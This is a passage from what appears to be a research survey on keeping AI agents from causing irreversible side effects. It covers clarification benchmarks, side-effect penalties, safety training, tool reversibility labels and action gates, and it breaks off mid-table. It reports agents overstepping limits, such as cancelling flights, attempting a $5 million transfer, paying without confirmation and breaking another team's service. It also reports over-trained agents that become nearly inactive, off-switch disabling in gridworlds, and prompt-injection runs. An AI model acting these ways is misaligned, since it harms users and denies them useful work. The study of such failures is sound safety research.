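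Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for the information they need. They took 300 database and programming tasks and hid three to five essential facts in each, or made the instructions ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. Given all the information and up to three attempts, four leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4–24%.

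These pass rates exaggerate the weakness, because an agent failed a task if it missed just one necessary question. The share of gaps that each agent asked about is a better measure. It ranged from 14% to 61% in the database tasks and from 24% to 36% in the programming tasks. OpenAI's models asked about few of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only about a third of its questions there were relevant.

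Most gaps became visible only after the work began. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written instructions. A user therefore can't rely on an agent to ask all its questions at the start.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out, and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree. To get a pair right, an agent must complete the first task and explicitly decline or ask about the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

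On average, the 17 models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The test is somewhat harsh, since an agent that stopped without explaining itself failed even if it did no harm. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5. Later models may do better, as GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of unauthorised actions in OpenAI's simulated offices suggests.

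Two of the findings are especially relevant to irreversible actions. The models were no better at holding back when a task would change something (right 58.5% of the time) than when it only asked for a report (61.8%). They also often ignored warnings they had already received. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information. Such an agent needs a reason to act on what it has read more than it needs a better detector of unfamiliar situations.

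Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another test, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In the theory, the agent always asks before it acts, so asking after the cancellation doesn't help.

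### Can agents learn to ask better questions?

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They then trained a small model with two rewards, one for asking only when a query was ambiguous and one for asking a question whose answer made the correct response more likely. On three sets of question-answering tasks, it beat the best competing method, which used a larger model.

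Trinh and colleagues also rewarded a model for asking relevant questions about information missing from its tasks. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database work and programming. This is good evidence that agents can learn when to ask, at least where trainers know which facts are missing. But in ordinary work, situations where a question would prevent a disaster may be too rare for an agent to get much practice.

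An agent that asked too many questions would be useless. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents that encounter faults in their environment, therefore counts both continuing after there is enough evidence to stop and handing over a problem the agent could still have solved as errors. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing details, recommends asking only when the value of the information outweighs the disruption. But an agent that underestimates the chance that a volume is live will still see no reason to ask.

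### When a dangerous case looks familiar

The method can fail completely when a live volume looks like a test volume. Suppose the agent describes volumes only by their names, and the mentor has approved deleting several with "test" in the name. A new volume called "test-data" seems familiar to the agent, so it deletes the volume without asking, although customers are using it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes local generalisation, which fails here because two volumes with almost the same description need opposite actions.

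Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a description based on size alone would wrongly place the two spots close together. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description would place them far apart. The agent's measure of familiarity has to reflect this better description, though the agent doesn't have to construct it.

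A better description of the volume would include which services have read from it recently and which environment it belongs to. An agent can often look these facts up without changing anything. The theory assumes that the agent already sees everything relevant about its situation, so it doesn't explain when the agent should look for more information. The agent at PocketOS guessed wrongly about what its deletion would affect, and asking only about unfamiliar names would not have corrected the guess.

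*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tests one way to make agents check an action before taking it. The agent writes down specific ways the action could be wrong, then tests each of them. For a deletion, one entry might be "a live service is using this volume". Writing down these possible problems before testing them raised the share of tasks completed by 8.9 percentage points, compared with letting the agent come up with them as it went along. When the agent instead listed what had to be true for the action to be right, writing the list in advance raised the share by only 3.4 points.

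The paper also compares this method with ACCORD, a checker that approves an action unless it finds a confirmed violation. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the checker never looked at the application containing the fault, compared with 11.3% of failures for the method that looks for errors. The agent still has to suspect the right problem, but it no longer has to notice something strange before it checks. A human mentor needs the same facts as the agent, because a mentor who sees only the name "test-data" in an approval request may make the same mistake.

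## Can an agent be trained to avoid lasting side effects?

An agent that doesn't suspect a problem won't ask for help with it. Its designer can instead train it to avoid lasting changes that its task doesn't require. One way is to deduct from the agent's reward when it makes such changes, which is called a side-effect penalty. These penalties have worked fairly well in simulated worlds. In the smallest of these worlds, a program can calculate exactly what an agent's actions have made impossible. Nobody can make that calculation for a company's computers, so developers of language models mostly train against particular kinds of damage. This can greatly reduce those kinds of damage, but in one test it left small models less careful with unfamiliar tools.

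### What a task reward leaves out

If a designer rewards an agent only for finishing its task, the agent has no reason to protect anything else. It will break a vase to save a step. The designer could deduct points for broken vases, but there are too many possible side effects to list. A ban on all irreversible actions would be too strict, because some tasks require them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

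Language-model agents can meet their goal and still do damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets, checking whether each agent met its goal and whether it made any unauthorised changes. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. Training that rewarded only success would have reinforced those runs too. Ambiguous requests led to violations in 38.8% of runs, the highest rate, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap in the tasks.

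### Two side-effect penalties

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the present state of the world and *s*′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how much *s* differs from *s*′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette but doesn't break a vase to shorten its path.

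The simplest choice of *d* depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The trouble is that once the agent has broken one vase, it can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, takes account of how much the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

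*R*(*s*, *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the agent's best chance of ever getting there. The agent loses points for each state that has become harder to reach and gains none for states that have become easier.

One of their tests is a gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares, in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route it pushes the box sideways and can push it back later. The goal is worth 50 points, and each move costs 1.

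Suppose the short route takes 5 moves, the long one takes 7, and the agent and the box have 20 possible arrangements, all reachable at the start. Pushing the box into the corner makes 15 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 15/20 = 0.75. Pushing it sideways makes only 2 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1. One of those 2 is the starting arrangement, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it.

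Attainable utility preservation, a method from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals where relative reachability uses states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and unrelated to the task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to score on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

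reward(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and each sum runs over all the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the agent has three auxiliary goals for the box: to have it by the far wall, in its original place, or in the corner. If the agent does nothing, it could score 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7 on them. After a sideways push it could score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a total change of 0.3. After the corner push it could score 0, 0 and 1.0, a total change of 2.1. Dividing each total change by 2.5, the sum of the scores for doing nothing, gives a penalty of 0.12 for the sideways push and 0.84 for the corner push.

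With a weight of 10 for every penalty, and leaving out charges that both routes share, the scores are:

| Penalty | Box pushed into the corner | Box pushed sideways | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 43 | Corner |
| Can the agent get back to the start? | 35 | 33 | Corner |
| Relative reachability | 37.5 | 42 | Sideways |
| Attainable utility preservation | 36.6 | 41.8 | Sideways |

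The two methods also treat gains differently. Under attainable utility preservation, the agent loses points even when a goal becomes easier, as the third one does after the corner push. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch can better pursue almost any goal, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements people want.

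### Choosing the baseline

A penalty for side effects can create new problems if it measures change from the wrong baseline. The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but using it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting state can't be restored. An agent penalized for this takes the sushi off the belt, although its task is only to walk to a goal.

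Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this interference, but it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent loses points for as long as the vase is safe. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

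The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Krakovna and colleagues scaled their results so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The table shows their results for the version of relative reachability in which a state counts as harder to reach the more steps it takes to get there.

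| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | Near 1 |
| Inaction throughout | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Near 1 |

With the wrong baseline, the agent did worse than it did with no penalty at all.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent schedules a script to delete a folder at midnight. Just afterwards, the folder is intact and the agent could still cancel the script, so the penalty is small. By midnight, the scheduled deletion is part of the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized when it happens. The remedy is to forecast what happens if the agent schedules the script and then does nothing, and compare that with a forecast in which it does nothing at all. The folder disappears only in the first forecast. This method requires a model of the world good enough to predict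 what the script will do.

Doing nothing may also be a poor standard. An agent driving along a winding road will crash if it stops steering, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that it is hard to define one for every task.

### From small grids to SafeLife

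Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five gridworlds, which tested whether an agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five tests, relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed three, and an ordinary agent passed two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the comparison is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure reachable states or attainable goals.

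Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate test. This is probably because a crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, including the one the designer forgot to mention.

The methods had considerable help in these tests. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The designer of a real agent has no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does useful work, which at least errs on the side of caution.

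*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns reward for building or removing some patterns of cells and may destroy others by accident. Small disturbances can spread long after the agent has left. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), SafeLife therefore keeps the world running after the agent finishes and averages the damage over that period.

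In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from images of the world without being told which patterns mattered. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

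| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more fragile ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

This is a good result for a method that was given no information about the fragile patterns. An agent trained with a cruder penalty, on every change from the starting state, did less damage on two of the static tasks but earned less reward, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

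Even the best result leaves more than a quarter of the damage, which is far too much if one mistake can destroy the only copy of a database. The penalty also shapes only the agent's final behavior. Turner and colleagues warn that the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training, so training has to take place where mistakes don't matter.

### Foresight comes from the designer

A side-effect penalty can work even on a myopic agent if the designer penalizes the action itself for the later harm it is expected to cause. In the storage-volume example, a 10-point penalty lowers the myopic agent's reward for deleting from 1 to −9, so it asks first. The agent doesn't need to look ahead because the designer has already estimated the later harm. If the designer deducted the points only when the customers' service failed, the penalty would have no effect on the agent.

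Attainable utility preservation can provide some of this foresight automatically, because the auxiliary goals can be evaluated over a long horizon even if the agent plans over a short one. In the five gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996, so the penalty for the current step reflected any lasting loss of options. When they lowered the discount factor, the penalty depended on the agent's immediate surroundings, and the agent lost points just for moving.

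Neither method would produce the penalty of 10 for deleting the volume, however, because that figure came from the chance that customers were using the data and the damage if they were. Under relative reachability, deleting a volume that has no copy makes about as many states unreachable whether it holds customers' bookings or random test data. Adjusting either method to reflect the data's value requires the designer to know something about what matters. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. With attainable utility preservation, a designer could add "keep the booking service running" to the auxiliary goals, so that deleting the live volume would incur a larger penalty than deleting a test copy.

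A benefit for computer work is that an agent can lower its penalty by backing up a volume before deleting it, because it can still return to the earlier state.

The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a 1,000-bit file has about 10³⁰¹ possible contents. Attainable utility preservation needs only a value for each auxiliary goal, but it still requires estimating how each command would change those values.

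### Training Codex with a simulated user

OpenAI took a more direct approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI had already seen this problem in earlier models, so it could reward the right behaviour without calculating which states were still reachable.

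This problem resembles the sushi example. An agent that treats the initial state of the files as correct has a reason to remove anything the user adds later. Training with a simulated user teaches the agent that other people may change its environment while it works.

It is hard to tell how much the training helped. OpenAI had already used the same simulated user for GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored lower, and it hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked the training.

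The reward also covers only one kind of damage. OpenAI warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to a command that erases data, and this can happen without any conflicting edit. The model scored only 8% on the longer test of users' edits, which suggests that it learned something fairly narrow.

Other researchers reward safe behaviour more broadly. *RUBAS* (2026) uses a grader that reads an agent's whole run and scores its choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its replies and its helpfulness. Scoring the inputs separately helps here because the danger of a delete command depends on what it deletes. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also rewards whole runs, so that the agent learns when to check, proceed or refuse. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in a sandbox and found that they became safer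 while remaining useful. The training targeted malicious users and tool outputs, so the result is weaker evidence about accidents.

Developers usually train a model further after its safety training, which could weaken its effect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained first on comparisons of safer and less safe behaviour, and then on comparisons of more and less helpful behaviour, kept 84% of the safety gain.

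### Penalising harm to bystanders

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tried an explicit penalty on language-model agents. Two agents worked on separate tasks in the same code repository. One needed a change to a file that only the other could edit, and the reviewer who should have approved it was unavailable. The agent with edit access often made the change anyway as a favour. In each task, the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team, but a more careful change would have worked for everyone.

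The penalty lowered the agents' score for harming the absent team, and the agents also received repeated feedback about the harm. It didn't alter the model's weights, so any improvement came from what the agents read during the run. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 200:

| Condition | Harmful favours | Safe favours | No favour |
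|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty with feedback | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Feedback naming the change that broke the service | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also made the agents less willing to help, and in one case an agent withheld a safe change. But safe favours still became more common, because the agents often found a careful alternative. In one task, an agent with the penalty created a separate size limit for the service that needed one, instead of raising the limit for every service as it did without the penalty.

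Precise feedback without a penalty prevented nearly as much harm and did less to discourage agents from helping. Choudhury and colleagues could give this feedback because their tests revealed the damage after each task. The agents learned from damage already done, which is acceptable when someone can revert an edit to a program but not when the first mistake is permanent.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models and adjusts λ after each observed result. The method controls the long-run rate of harm, but Overman and Bayati describe it as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

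### Does the training carry over to unfamiliar tools?

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. They trained small models on examples of office work with 18 tools for email, calendars, contacts and task lists. In the examples, the agent always asked the user before making an irreversible call, which they define as one that deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The models' instructions also stated this rule.

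The original model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. The first trained version made none and completed over 99% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the original.

They then gave the models 547 tasks in an online shop, with 17 tools that had not appeared in training. The rule was the same, but the irreversible actions were now buying, cancelling and refunding.

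| Version of the model | Irreversible calls without confirmation | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 74.4% |
| Trained on office examples | 24 | 82.6% |
| Same, with each tool's effects in its description and some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% |
| Same as the second row, with examples of declining when no tool fits | 64 | 73.9% |
| Second row, trained further on pairs of good and bad actions | 5 | 67.1% |

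After the office training, the model completed more shop tasks but asked less often before spending money. The trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. When the simulated user objected to the wording of an answer, the model could pay a second time.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. The office examples never marked which tools had irreversible effects, so the model could learn to ask before deleting a calendar event without learning why. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions and varying the names helped only a little, and the drop from 24 to 19 could be due to chance.

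Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls in the shop rising from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39 after training. The comparison makes the training look a little worse than it was, because the original versions completed few tasks and one of them rarely managed to call a tool, so they had fewer chances to do harm.

These models had at most about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger ones may generalise better. But an office test alone would have shown complete success in this experiment, so a developer can't infer from a good score on familiar tools that an agent will be careful with new ones.

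### The cost in needless caution

A general penalty can easily be too high. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each volume it deletes, deleting a live volume does 1,000 points of harm, and the designer deducts 10 points for every deletion, live or not. The agent then does better to ask each time and earn 0. If 1 volume in 100 is live, that is the right result, because deleting 100 volumes would gain 100 points and lose 1,000. If only 1 in 10,000 is live, deleting 10,000 volumes would gain 10,000 points and lose 1,000. The agent still asks about every volume, including thousands that nobody needs, and the designer loses 9,000 points of useful work.

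In two experiments, training made agents almost completely inactive. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues made λ large enough. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B, one of the small models, with extra examples in which it had to decline because the necessary tool was missing. It then committed no safety violations in the shop, but its average number of tool calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01. It completed 17.4% of the tasks, about half as many as without the extra examples.

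The careful version in the last row of the table had a smaller drawback. It made 5 unconfirmed calls, compared with 24 for a version that had the same amount of further training without the bad examples, but its completion rate on shop tasks was 16.6 percentage points lower.

However, more safety training doesn't always lead to more needless questions. In some office tasks, the user told the agent to cancel an event and said it didn't need to ask first. The original Qwen3-4B completed only 32% of these tasks, while the trained versions completed at least 96%. They had learned to accept permission the user had already given, although the same training had made them worse at seeking permission in the shop.

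## Can software tell in advance whether an action can be undone?

Kovalenko and Redchych's small models learned to ask before deleting a calendar event, but spent money in an online shop without asking. A separate program could predict before each tool call whether anyone could undo it, and an action gate could use the prediction. Researchers have tried to derive the answer from a formal description of the world, learn it from experience, look it up in a hand-written table, and get it from a language model. These methods can recognise obvious cases, such as sending an email, but none can determine from the text of a delete command alone whether another copy of the data exists.

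### Undoing an action as a planning problem

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state to another. Planning researchers call an action reversible if some sequence of later actions, called a reverse plan, restores the earlier state. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) study reversibility in STRIPS, a simple planning language. A state in STRIPS is a set of true facts. Each action is defined by the facts that must be true beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false.

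One of their examples has a single fact, *f*, and two actions. The action del-f is possible only when *f* is true, and makes it false. The action add-f is always possible, and makes *f* true. Del-f is reversible, because *f* must have been true before it and add-f makes it true again. Add-f is not reversible in general, because *f* could have been true or false before it and no single reverse plan is right in both cases. Overwriting a file has the same problem on a larger scale, since many different earlier files lead to the same result and only a saved copy shows which one to restore.

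The answer therefore depends on which earlier states are possible. Faber and colleagues call an action *a* uniformly *S*-reversible if, for every state in the set *S* where *a* is possible, doing *a* and then the same sequence of actions π leads back to that state. If *S* contains only states in which *f* is false, del-f always undoes add-f. For a storage volume, *S* might contain only the states in which somebody holds a current copy and can restore it. Deleting the volume is reversible for that set but not for the set of all states.

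No known method finds reverse plans quickly in every case, because even the simplest version of the task is NP-complete for plans of reasonable length. In tests, one program found reverse plans for artificial problems with up to 150 facts within a 20-minute limit. A more general program, which can handle a restricted set of states, failed at seven facts. A company would also have to write down what every command on its computers requires and changes before it could use either program.

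### Learning from the order of events

A learning agent usually has no such description. Google's 2021 post *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that judging reversibility takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which reinforcement learning agents normally lack. The post describes a method from *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) that learns from the order in which events happen.

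The method takes pairs of moments from records of the agent's behaviour and trains a model to predict which came first. Nobody has to label the data, because the records already contain the right order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. For example, an agent may see a door go from open to closed about as often as the reverse, but it only sees a glass go from whole to broken.

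However, the order also depends on what agents and people usually do. If nobody at a company has ever reopened an archived project, archiving looks irreversible even though it takes one click to reverse. That mistake only makes the agent too careful, but the opposite mistake is more dangerous. If engineers delete a test database every evening and recreate it every morning, the records show databases disappearing and coming back. Deletion then looks reversible, and the agent may assume that deleting the production database is reversible too.

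*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for comparing events only within a fixed time window, which can miss a long route back, and for using one threshold for all actions, which someone must retune for each new environment. The paper proposes a running estimate of reversibility, with an adjustable number of steps for the return, and pairs it with a way to roll the agent back. But an estimate based on experience still needs examples of the harmful action, which have to come from a simulator or from accidents elsewhere.

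### The labels that tools already carry

For an agent that calls tools, the people who build a tool could simply declare what it does. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to tools. A server offers the tools, and a host, the application in which the agent runs, forwards the agent's calls to it. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) describe four optional labels that a server can attach to each tool:

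| Label | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something and do not only add to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes |

A host that follows these cautious assumptions treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But the labels are only hints, and a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The standard therefore requires hosts to distrust labels unless they trust the server.

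Many tools have no safety labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers in the official MCP registry and found that 58.8% of the tools had none. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that labels were widely used but gave only coarse hints about what a call would do.

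Destructive tools need labels most, but they often lack them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of a sample of servers. Its rough estimates are that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 43–88%), and that another 20% had only the label. In 39 of the 41 open-source hosts it studied, labelling a tool as destructive didn't change what happened when an agent called it.

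### Five levels of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a more detailed vocabulary called Reversibility Classes. In their scheme, exact restoration requires a saved earlier state, the authority to restore it and no outside observer. These conditions separate the second level in the table from those below it.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
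| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make good the effect | Never act without explicit permission |

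A program assigns the class by looking up the tool in a registry. Each tool has a base class that reflects the worst it can do, and rules can lower the class for particular arguments (the inputs the agent supplies). For example, if a file-editing tool can preview a change without making it, a rule can give previews a lower class. The program applies the first rule that matches and otherwise keeps the base class. Waghmare and Sufi advise describing the safe form of a call narrowly and not just checking for dangerous words. Checking that a database command begins with SELECT isn't enough to show it is safe, because such a command usually only reads data but can call a function that changes it.

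Any call the program doesn't recognise gets R4, unless a trusted server has labelled the tool. Labelled tools get R0 if they are read-only. Other labelled tools get R4 if they deal with outside parties. If they are confined to a closed system, they get R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't. A company can lower a class if it documents the reason. For example, it can treat a private file edit as R1 if a backup is confirmed first. It can't lower the class of a disclosure this way.

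The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It rates 333 of them R0 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something are therefore irreversible by this standard, although these counts don't measure how often agents use them.

The tools' own labels could be compared with the registry for 481 tools. The two gave different classes for 118 tools and would have led to different approval decisions for 61. Of those 61, 20 would have needed approval only under the registry and 41 only under the labels. No combination of the four labels can express "compensable", so by the registry's standard the labels misclassified all 13 comparable R2 tools. But the registry is itself a draft written with AI assistance, so a disagreement doesn't show which is right.

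Sufi then reviewed 150 of the registry's ratings, mostly by approving batches of ratings an AI had suggested. He rated 148 tools, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry. Of the rest, 67 were higher and only six lower. The disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Registry class | Tools rated in the review | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
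| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The overall match rate of about half may understate the registry's accuracy, because the review included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. The R1 result is still worrying, because R1 is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking, and the review moved 30 of its 31 tools to a class that requires approval.

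### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their system to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The runs came from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, and τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An attacker had planted instructions in 949 of the runs, and the attack achieved its goal in 47 of those. The other 1,209 runs involved no attack. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a particular action.

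Their session guard uses the five classes, but once the agent has read any data in a run, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a simple rule that asks a person before every call that changes something. An approval point is a call at which the policy would have stopped to ask a person.

| Policy | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval points in harmless runs |
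|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard covered 11 more attack actions for nine more approval points, but all 11 depend on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible data leak, since a web address can itself contain a secret. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web retrieval as ordinary reading, the guard covered 18, the same as the simple rule. The five levels therefore did not help detect attacks in this test, and neither version required much less approval than the simple rule. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, the guard would have let only 119 finish without interruption.

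Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the registry's ratings are accurate, that the guard would stop all attacks or that it would reduce harm in real use. The replay couldn't show what the agent or the user would have done after a request for approval. It is especially weak evidence about accidents, because the harmful actions in it came from attackers. Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of the rules, and all of them passed, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows them.

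### Searching for a way back

The registry gives each tool call a class but doesn't construct a way to undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe an action gate that does. An expert in each field writes a table of how every tool can be undone, and the program searches this table for a reverse plan. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, where *w* is the expert's confidence in the entry:

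| How the action can be undone | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* | A pair of tools that set and clear the same entry |
| It is reversible while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a flight reservation |
| Another step makes up for it at a cost | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
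| It uses up something that can't be replaced | 0 | Using a single-use certificate |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate to a customer |

The program works backwards from the agent's most recent call and looks for an undo step for each one. It checks conditions against the current database, not against the agent's beliefs. The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

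score(π) = min φ(*u*) over all undo steps *u* in π.

If the program can't complete a reverse plan, or the score is below 0.80, it vetoes the call.

Suppose an agent adds a bag to a reservation, moves the passenger to a later flight and is about to email a compensation certificate. Adding the bag scores 0.99. If the expert's confidence in the flight entry is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, changing the flight scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The first two steps together get the lower score, 0.855, and pass. The email scores 0, so the full sequence scores min(0.99, 0.855, 0) = 0, and the program vetoes it and gives the email as the reason. Averaging the scores would be far less safe, because nine perfectly reversible steps and one irreversible step would average 0.9 and pass.

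A drawback of taking the minimum is that small losses don't add up. Twenty flight changes, each with its own fee, would still score 0.855. The program adds up losses when choosing between reverse plans, but the total doesn't affect the veto. The program also never runs the reverse plan or simulates the result, so a mistake in the expert's table can let through an action that nobody can undo.

### What POLAR changed

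Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, with and without the gate. The table shows how the average task reward changed.

| Model | Airline reward without the gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
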